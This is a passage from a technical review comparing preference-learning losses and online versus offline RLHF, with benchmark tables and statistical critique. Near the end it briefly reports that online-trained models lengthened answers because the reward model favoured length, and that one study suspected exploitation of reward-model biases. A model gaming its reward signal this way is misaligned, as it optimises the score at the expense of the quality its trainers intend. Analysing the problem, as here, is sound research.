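| Base | ORPO, original version | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT checkpoint | ORPO, original version | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT checkpoint | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Base | ASFT, original version | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT checkpoint | ASFT, original version | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT checkpoint | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 | 10.6 |
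| SFT checkpoint | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Moving SFT into its own stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8 to 24.1, about level with DPO. The gain depended on removing the SFT term from ORPO's loss. Keeping that term when training from the SFT checkpoint gave a score of only 13.4.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the SFT term was redundant, because ORPO's preference term already contains $-\log p_c$:

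$$-\log p_c - \log(1-p_r) + \log\big[p_c(1-p_r) + p_r(1-p_c)\big]$$

The first two parts are ASFT's preference term. The last part makes the loss pairwise, but it also cancels any gradient that would raise or lower both log-odds together. For example, when $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal, the whole expression is $\log 2$ whatever their value. ORPO's preference term therefore does not have the same effect as supervised fine-tuning, and the experiment supports the change better than the algebra does.

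The team then added a beta that multiplies the log-odds. A beta of 1 reproduces the original preference terms. Compared with that setting, tuning beta raised the length-controlled win rate on Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. In a summarisation task, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. Without this tuning, ORPO would have finished about 2 points below DPO on Llama 3.1 8B instead of 1.4 above it.

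For the main comparison, the team took SFT checkpoints trained on UltraChat, a set of model-written conversations, and trained them for one pass over UltraFeedback. The summarisation task used Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared 500 of each model's summaries with reference summaries. For mathematics, the team trained Qwen 2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and averaged their scores on six tests that need no judge.

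| Method | Summarisation, Llama 3B | Length-controlled win rate, Llama 3B | Length-controlled win rate, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| *Pairwise* | | | | | | |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
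| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| *Pointwise* | | | | | | |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On summarisation, seven of the eight methods scored between 90% and 93%. With 500 comparisons the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the differences among those seven are too small to rank them reliably. All eight beat the SFT checkpoint by more than 50 points.

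On Llama 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks, with an average lead of 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B. At 3B the lead shrank to 0.5 points. The pairwise methods also led on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2's uncorrected win rate at that size, but there was no difference on MT-Bench.

The mathematics results make it less likely that the pattern is just a judge's preference for a certain style. The two groups overlapped at 7B, but at 14B all four pairwise methods led, by 1.5 points on average. The pairwise methods scored 54–55% on MATH-500, compared with 50–51% for the pointwise methods, but the pointwise Cal-DPO had the highest GSM8K score.

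### Whether any method beats DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues write in their introduction that, after tuning, all methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO", but their tables support a weaker claim. On Llama 8B, DPO had the lowest length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard score of the four pairwise methods. ORPO's win rate was 1.4 points higher than DPO's, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each score, and SimPO's Arena-Hard score was 2.5 points higher, with overlapping confidence intervals. These gaps are small enough that "similarly" is a fair description.

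ORPO's lead over DPO on the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 28.6 to 23.7, is less likely to be noise because it is more than two and a half standard errors. Part of the lead probably comes from longer answers, because the length correction removes most of it. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-controlled win rate and SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score.

DPO did best on mathematics at 7B and tied with ORPO at 14B, so no alternative beat it everywhere. A developer with one task might still gain a point or two from another pairwise loss, but could not tell in advance which loss to choose.

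The table's scores are also slightly too high for every method, because the team used the same benchmark scores to pick each method's best run. To check that the pattern did not depend on a few lucky runs, the team averaged the three best runs of each method on Llama 8B. Every pairwise average was still above every pointwise one. ORPO's top three runs varied the most, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points against 0.7 for DPO, and their average of 25.7 was slightly below DPO's 26.2. ORPO may therefore need more careful tuning to reach its best score.

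The team concludes that the ranking type matters most and the choice of score is secondary. In its cleanest test, it put each of two further scores from other papers into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise version did better in all four comparisons, by 0.2 and 0.3 points on Qwen 7B and by 0.9 and 2.4 points on Qwen 14B.

But the one of those scores based on the forward KL divergence did badly in either form. With it, the pairwise loss averaged 28.4 on Qwen 14B, below all four of the original pointwise methods and 4.4 points below DPO. The choice of score seems secondary only among scores that already work well, such as DPO's log-ratio and ORPO's log-odds. On Mistral 7B, SimPO also beat IPO by 6.4 points on Arena-Hard, even though both are pairwise, so there are large differences that ranking type does not explain.

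### Why pairwise losses might do better

The proposed cause is the difference between prompts described above, which Gorbatovski and colleagues call prompt bias. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's limited capacity to remove prompt bias instead of learning to rank difficult pairs.

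If this explanation is right, the effect should be largest on tasks of medium difficulty. A model has enough capacity to both remove the bias and rank the pairs when the task is easy for it, but can't do much of either when the task is very hard. Summarisation would be the easy case, chat with a 3B model the hard one, and chat with 7B and 8B models in between.

The researchers tested the idea on small artificial networks. Each of 2,000 artificial prompts had two responses of different quality, and in one version they added the same bonus to both responses for about half of the prompts. All the losses ranked the responses equally well without the bonus. With it, pairwise losses ranked the responses more accurately in a network with three hidden units, while pointwise losses removed more of the bias. The results largely overlapped in networks with one hidden unit, and the accuracy gap disappeared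 in those with more than four.

Results from the full-sized models also give some support. On Llama 8B, models trained with pairwise losses retained more prompt bias in their scores, but the results at 3B were mixed.

This makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it causes the gap in chat scores. "Medium difficulty" is not measured independently here, so almost any pattern of results could fit the explanation. The limit on an 8-billion-parameter model during one pass over 61,000 pairs, or about 480 updates, may also be training time rather than capacity. Training for longer would help distinguish the two, since the gap should shrink if pointwise losses only need more updates.

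The SFT checkpoint can also change the ranking of the losses. When SFT used only 1–5% of the UltraChat data, DPO and IPO tended to do best. At 3%, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, although it was the weakest method with the full SFT data. A reference model may be more useful when the starting checkpoint is poor.

### Twenty variants with shared settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared more losses but tuned them less. Its main experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with DPO and 19 variants, five times with each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and the trained models were evaluated on the GSM8K test set.

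| Method | Mean GSM8K score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| Hinge loss | 49.9 | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | −4.0 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 |

None of the 19 variants was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. The experiment does not establish Li's conclusion that changing the loss makes a difference of only about 1 point, because a difference can miss the significance threshold without being zero. The best estimate of ORPO's advantage over DPO is 4.1 points, and the averages span 8 points even without AlphaPO and SimPO.

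ORPO's result may be due more to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than to odds ratios. In a separate comparison at the same size, plain SFT on GSM8K's own solutions scored 54.4, higher than any preference method that used fixed pairs. ORPO, which includes an SFT term, scored almost the same. That term hurt performance in chat training on UltraFeedback, but it could well help on a task where copying correct solutions works.

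The runs also appear to have been short, since the listed settings imply about 150 updates if each micro-batch held one prompt. At the start of training, DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all weight every pair equally and push in the same direction, and the optimiser cancels most of the difference in how strongly they push. The losses behave differently only once some gaps have grown much wider than others, so a short run is a poor test of how they differ.

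### SimPO's settings

Li did not tune each variant and describes the settings as the methods' published defaults. For SimPO, Li lists a beta of 0.1 and a target margin ($\gamma$) of 0.5, so $\gamma/\beta$ is 5. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's own paper recommends a ratio of 0.5. Their best SimPO betas were 1 on both Llama models for chat and 2 on Mistral 7B.

With a ratio of 5, a typical token in the chosen response would have to be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected response to reach the target. Almost no realistic pair could do that. The weight on a pair, $\sigma(\gamma - \beta[\ell(y_c)-\ell(y_r)])$, therefore hardly falls as the chosen response pulls ahead:

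| Lead in average log-probability | Beta 0.1, margin 0.5 | Beta 1, margin 0.5 | Beta 2, margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

SimPO has no reference model, so this fading weight is its main restraint, and the settings in the first column nearly remove it. The 11.5-point loss was measured with an unusually low beta and a very demanding margin, so it is not good evidence about SimPO with suitable settings.

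Li did not repeat the run with a higher beta, so the result also does not prove that the settings caused the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a mathematics experiment with larger models from the same Qwen 2.5 family. Their search selected a beta of 20 for SimPO at both sizes, 200 times the value in Li's study. With that beta, SimPO trailed DPO by about 1.3 points on the average of six tests, and by 4.0 points on GSM8K at 7B. SimPO may therefore be somewhat weaker on mathematics, but probably by less than 11.5 points.

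For DPO on the same data, the search selected betas of 0.1 at 7B and 0.05 at 14B. Comparing the two methods at a shared beta of 0.1 is therefore unfair to SimPO, because that setting is good for DPO but poor for SimPO.

### Rankings across model sizes and tasks

Li also trained a smaller set of methods at four model sizes. The scores below are on GSM8K. The strict score counts only correct answers in the expected format, while the flexible score also counts those in other formats.

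| Method | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranked last at 1.5B and first at 7B, while SFT went from first to last. Li attributes this reversal to model size. Much of the reversal disappears with the flexible score, on which DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth of the five methods at 7B. On the strict score at 7B, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1 point. A bug made repeated runs identical, so these 7B results are effectively single runs.

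The 3B results mostly reflect formatting. Before training, the model solved 62.9% of the problems under flexible scoring but 10.7% under strict scoring. Training with SFT or DPO raised the strict score, but every method with a reported flexible score lost around 20 points on that score. On the strict score alone, SFT looks like an improvement, even though the model became much worse at producing a correct answer in any format.

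The larger model was also trained differently, with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li ran both training methods at 3B and found almost no difference. However, the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO, 18.04 and 6.90, match the scores from earlier full-training runs to the second decimal place. That would be a surprising coincidence, so the check needs repeating.

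LoRA also usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, but the 7B runs kept the same $10^{-6}$. SFT gained only 0.6 points in those runs, which suggests that some of the models barely changed. A loss whose gradient hardly shrinks during training could have an advantage in such a run, and SimPO's settings produced that kind of loss. This could explain why the same settings came last at one size and first at another, though nobody has tested it.

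The differences between methods nearly vanished on other tasks. At 1.5B, five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. On three tests of general reasoning, six methods spanned 0.47 points, and none differed from the original model by more than 0.3. The 19.3-point gap on GSM8K is between an online reinforcement-learning method and SimPO, so it doesn't measure the effect of choosing among DPO variants. DPO, IPO and KTO were only 3.2 points apart.

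Li concludes from the small spread on MATH that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. That is true of these models, but they were trained only on grade-school problems and apparently learned little that transferred. The spread on MATH is within the standard error of a single score, which is about 0.6 points. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on a broader set of mathematics pairs, methods differed by more than 4 points on MATH-500 at both model sizes. Training on harder problems can evidently reveal differences that training on GSM8K did not.

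### Combining parts of different losses

Combining the useful ideas from several variants might work better than any single variant. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RainbowPO* by sorting the changes in more than ten DPO variants into seven components and adding them to DPO one at a time. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to pair the best of five responses to each prompt with the worst.

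One of the components is new. SimPO can be rewritten as length-normalised DPO with an imaginary reference model that always prefers the chosen response by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues therefore mixed this imaginary reference with the real one:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\ell(y_c)-\ell(y_r)] - \alpha\beta\,[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)] - (1-\alpha)\gamma\Big)$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's average log-probability per token. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives length-normalised DPO, and setting it to 0 gives SimPO. Another component, contextual scaling, multiplies the implicit margin by a number that depends on how uncertain the reference model is about the responses' tokens.

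The next table gives the change in length-controlled win rate from adding each component, with a GPT-4 judge. DPO alone scored 41.9.

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.4 | – |
| Mixed reference | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Target margin | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Rejection sampling of responses | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| IPO's squared loss | −2.4 | – |
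| SFT term | – | −4.4 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so several of these changes could be noise. Length normalisation is one of the better-supported components. It shortened the average answer from 2,169 to 1,942 characters while the uncorrected win rate barely changed, which suggests the improvement came mostly from equally good but shorter answers. The drop in score from the SFT term agrees with the results for ORPO above.

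The final method, RainbowPO, combines length normalisation, the mixed reference and contextual scaling. It scored 51.7, compared with 41.9 for DPO alone. About 1.1 points of the increase came from changing the learning-rate warm-up, which is not part of the loss. The paper also reports a better-tuned DPO run that scored 43.7, which reduces the gain over DPO from 9.8 points to 8.0.

Ablations only partly support the claim that all components of the finished method are necessary. The score fell by 6.0 points without length normalisation and by 3.1 without contextual scaling. Removing the mixed reference lowered the score by only 1.1 points with the GPT-4 judge, and raised it by 0.7 with a Llama 3 70B judge. The mixed reference may add little once the other two components are in place.

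RainbowPO's advantage over SimPO also depended on training length. After one epoch, the two scored 48.1 and 48.0. After three epochs, RainbowPO led by 3.3 points because SimPO had hardly improved. These results come from one model and one benchmark, with settings chosen on that same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

The size of SimPO's lead over DPO varies widely even among these controlled studies:

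| Study | Model and measure | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, one epoch | Llama 3 8B Instruct, length-controlled win rate | +10.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, three epochs | Llama 3 8B Instruct, length-controlled win rate | +4.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, length-controlled win rate | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics average | −1.3 |
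| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | +2.0 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | −11.5 |

Between the first two rows, longer training and further tuning raised DPO's score by 5.7 points and SimPO's by 0.4. SimPO's advantage after one epoch was therefore twice its later size. The difference between the second and third rows may come from the data, since Zhao and colleagues trained the model on its own responses and Gorbatovski and colleagues used the fixed responses in UltraFeedback, but the starting models and the amount of tuning also differed.

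SimPO and ORPO do not need a reference model, which saves memory during training. For a team whose hardware can barely hold the model, that may be a better reason to choose one of them than an expected gain of a point or two in these scores.

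## Fixed data, online training and the reward model

Most of the comparisons so far used offline training on a fixed set of pairs. In online training, the model keeps writing new responses as it learns. Published estimates of the benefit of online training range from slightly below zero to about 30 points.

### What changes when the model writes its own data

Online methods all repeat the cycle of generating, scoring and updating described earlier for PPO, sometimes with an automatic checker in place of the reward model. They turn the scores into updates differently:

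- PPO compares each response's score with the prediction of a value model, an extra network that learns what score to expect. It also limits how much one batch of responses can change the model.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.
- Online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, also samples several responses. It pairs the best with the worst and applies the ordinary DPO loss.

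If $r_i$ is the score of response $i$ in a group of $N$, GRPO weights that response by its advantage,

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

in the version that Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used for *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The five responses in the earlier pairing example scored −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54, an average of −4.35. Their advantages are therefore 3.42, 1.13, 0.17, −0.55 and −4.19. GRPO would make the first three more likely and the last two less likely, while online DPO would train only on the first against the last.

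Neither method learns from a prompt if all the responses to it get the same score. With a mathematics checker, this happens whenever the model gets every attempt right or every attempt wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped roughly half of their mathematics prompts for this reason.

Training schedules range from offline to online, depending on how often the model that writes the responses is updated. If this generator is a separate copy of the model being trained and receives the newest weights every $s$ training steps, training is fully online when $s$ is 1, semi-online when $s$ is larger, and offline when the generator never changes. Updates can also be much less frequent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that Anthropic, in its early work, retrained both the reward model and the language model about once a week on new human feedback, which substantially raised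 the models' Elo ratings in annotators' comparisons.

The developer therefore has to choose the scorer, the prompts, the number of responses per prompt, the strength of the KL penalty and the refresh schedule. Lanchantin and colleagues gained nothing from using more than eight responses per prompt in GRPO, or from pairing every correct response with every incorrect one in online DPO. When the reference model stayed fixed during online training on mathematics, the generator drifted towards very short answers and its reward on held-out problems fell. Updating the reference model along with the generator made this less likely.

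### PPO and DPO on the same pairs

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT checkpoint on each of five datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. Both methods used the same pairs, and PPO's prompts also came from these pairs. Chatbot Arena had 20,465 pairs, and the other four datasets had 60,908 each. The last four columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
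|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean difference | | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO had the higher average on every dataset, and the mean difference of 0.7 points is statistically significant. The category means are less reliable because some depend mostly on one dataset. Excluding Chatbot Arena turns the 2.3-point gain in safety into a 0.2-point loss, and excluding Nectar reduces the gain in reasoning from 1.3 points to 0.3. Coding is the only category that improved on all five datasets.

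The PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics and reasoning problems step by step, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning. They also averaged 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, nevertheless calls them "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*.

The team repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. The paper's text describes DPO as better there, but its table lists scores of 64.9 for PPO and 64.1 for DPO.

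Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found much larger differences. They trained Llama 2 7B to give safe answers. Starting from a checkpoint fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5% and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, but the resulting model was still much less helpful than the PPO model.

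Xu and colleagues also trained Code Llama 34B to solve programming problems, using test cases instead of a reward model. The scores below are the share of introductory problems in the APPS benchmark that each model solved within five attempts.

| Training | Solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
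| + slowly moving reference model | 44.4% |

Three techniques raised PPO from 20 points below the SFT checkpoint to 6 points above it. A team that tried only the first version would have concluded that PPO was far worse than DPO. Xu and colleagues do not report a similar effort to improve iterative DPO, so the 10-point gap in the final scores may partly reflect the extra work on PPO. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored 29.4%, below SFT's 30.0%.

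On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, offline DPO solved none, while SFT solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. The DPO model wrote meaningless snippets, so its training had probably failed, and the result is poor evidence of what DPO can do with suitable settings.

### When every algorithm is online

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, made the largest comparison of algorithms. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 17 algorithms in over 3,500 runs, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. Their version of DPO was online, so the study shows how PPO compares with simpler methods when DPO also gets fresh responses, but not whether online training beats offline.

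The next table gives some win rates against the SFT model, measured with the larger of two Gemma evaluators. REINFORCE is an older, simpler algorithm related to PPO. The baseline is an expected score it subtracts from each reward. Best-of-N cloning generates several responses and trains the model to imitate the best.

| Algorithm | Summarisation | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
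| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO trailed online DPO by about 10 points on both tasks, although it had come out ahead in the 2024 studies. Much of PPO's earlier advantage may have come from training on fresh responses, which online DPO also does. Another possible explanation is that PPO has more settings to tune, and searching over three of them was not enough. The search left out batch size, which made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

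The ranking at the top is uncertain. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that their judge is right only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only 70% of comparisons. GRPO's 75% must therefore partly reflect chance, higher judge accuracy on these pairs, or a judge bias toward GRPO's style.

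### Better reward models, similar language models

Since the reward model supplies the training signal for PPO, a more accurate one should produce a better language model. Ivison and colleagues tested this by training reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets. Before using the reward models, they evaluated them on RewardBench and in a best-of-16 test, in which the reward model picks one of 16 responses from the SFT checkpoint and the score is the improvement over the checkpoint's usual answers.

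| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The 13B mixture reward model scored nearly 19 points higher on RewardBench than the 13B UltraFeedback one, but using it in PPO produced a slightly worse language model. The 70B UltraFeedback reward model raised the overall average by only 0.6 points, mostly because of a 5-point gain on GSM8K. It also worked well with a weaker KL penalty, so it needed less careful tuning.

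Even the GSM8K gain is uncertain. All the GSM8K scores in these experiments are multiples of half a point, which suggests the team used a sample of 200 problems. If so, the gain from 53 to 58 is ten more correct answers, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

The connection is probably weak partly because the two tasks differ. RewardBench pairs come from many sources and often contrast a good response with a clearly worse one. During PPO, the reward model has to rank similar responses from a single model, whose writing changes during training. The best-of-16 test is closer to this task, and the reward model that scored highest on it also gave the best final result, though four runs are too few to establish a pattern.

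In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Starting from the best model of a given size instead of the usual Llama 3 model raised RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%. In a separate test, a reward model built on the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint scored 84.2, compared with 72.9 for one built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Starting from a checkpoint that had also been through preference learning lowered the score by 3–5%. Ahrabian and colleagues did not use these reward models to train language models, and the gains may largely disappear at that stage.

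Compute also limits the size of reward models. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with PPO, OpenAI found that larger reward models, with up to 175 billion parameters, had lower validation loss but required much more compute and made training unstable. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for language models of every size.

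### Choosing the prompts

With PPO, a developer can add unlabelled prompts for a skill they want to improve. Ivison and colleagues tried this for mathematics, comparing 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics prompts from various sources and with prompts from GSM8K's own training set. With a 70B reward model and the GSM8K prompts, the GSM8K score rose from 46 at the SFT checkpoint to 62.

The prompts probably account for only about 4 points of this 16-point gain, because PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model had already reached 58 using about 61,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, however, mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because the reward model had been trained on too little mathematics to score the answers reliably.

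The team then built a general-purpose set by mixing mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback while keeping the total number of prompts the same. The overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models, and neither GSM8K nor coding scores improved consistently. On Llama 3 8B, the mixed prompts lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, mainly because reasoning fell by 20 points.

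Lanchantin and colleagues got better results from mixing mathematics prompts with prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the responses to the WildChat prompts. All three runs in the next table used online DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Training prompts | MATH-500 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
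| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| WildChat | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training only on WildChat prompts lowered the mathematics score by 12 points, while training on both kinds of prompts kept nearly all of each gain. The checker probably explains much of the difference from the 2024 result because, unlike a learned reward model, it does not become less reliable on unfamiliar problems.

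### The 2024 order of importance

Ivison and colleagues ranked preference data as the most important of the four factors they studied, followed by algorithm, reward model and prompts. The evidence for putting data first is good, since the 4.3-point gap between datasets of equal size is much larger than the other effects. On UltraFeedback, moving from DPO to PPO added 1.2 points, the 70B reward model added another 0.6, and mixed prompts lowered the score by 0.4.

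The order of the other three is less certain because the differences are small and come from single runs. It also depends on the task. In mathematics, the larger reward model raised scores by up to 5 points and PPO by at most 2.5, so the reward model would rank above the algorithm. Because the ranking reflects the options available at the time, it covers PPO and offline DPO but not online or semi-online DPO, which later turned out to be strong alternatives.

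### How fresh the responses need to be

Early work suggested that refreshing the data helps. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a version of DPO that gathered new responses between rounds scored higher than ordinary DPO on a separate reward model and was preferred in GPT-4's comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues tested more systematically how often to refresh by varying the number of updates between refreshes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics problems and on 1,000 WildChat prompts, so the two mathematics columns describe different models from the two chat columns.

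| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
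| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Here, GPT-4 Turbo is the judge for length-controlled win rates and GPT-4o is the judge for Arena-Hard. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on MATH-500 and by 29.9 points in length-controlled win rate. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every one. On chat, refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable. Refreshing every 10 updates scored about 7 points below fully online training on Arena-Hard, but their length-controlled win rates were almost the same.

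GRPO and online DPO had similar scores on mathematics, and each scored higher than the other on one of the chat benchmarks. In this comparison, whether the responses were freshly generated affected the results more than the choice between these two algorithms.

The size of the chat gain is somewhat uncertain. Answers became longer during online training because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher, and the team had to correct for length when choosing checkpoints. All the results also come from one starting model, and the reported errors do not include variation between training runs.

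*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference learning across languages, found the opposite. Its researchers trained EuroLLM-9B for Danish tasks both offline and online, using the same reward model. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They suggest that the model trained online had learned to exploit the reward model's biases, but both effects are small and they did not test this explanation separately. The offline pairs already contained the model's own responses, which may have left less for online training to add.

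### Why online training helps

An online run usually trains on responses from a more recent version of the model than an offline run does, uses a reward model that can generalize to responses nobody has labelled, and takes more computation. Any of these differences could produce online training's advantage by itself, so the useful experiments hold some of them fixed.

| Comparison | Same in both runs | What differs | Result |
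|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO and DPO | Labelled pairs | Freshness, reward model, algorithm and computation | PPO 0.7 points better |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online and offline DPO | Prompts, scorer and loss | Mainly freshness | Online 5.0 points better on MATH-500 |
| *CroCo*, online and offline DPO | Reward model | Mainly freshness | Offline about 0.6 points better |

The 2024 comparison of PPO and DPO cannot separate the explanations. The comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues comes much closer, because offline DPO used the same scorer as the online runs. Their measurements suggest that the offline run also kept generating responses throughout, but from the original model, so extra generation does not explain the gap either. One difference remains: some of the online runs also updated the reference model, which lets a model move further from its starting point.

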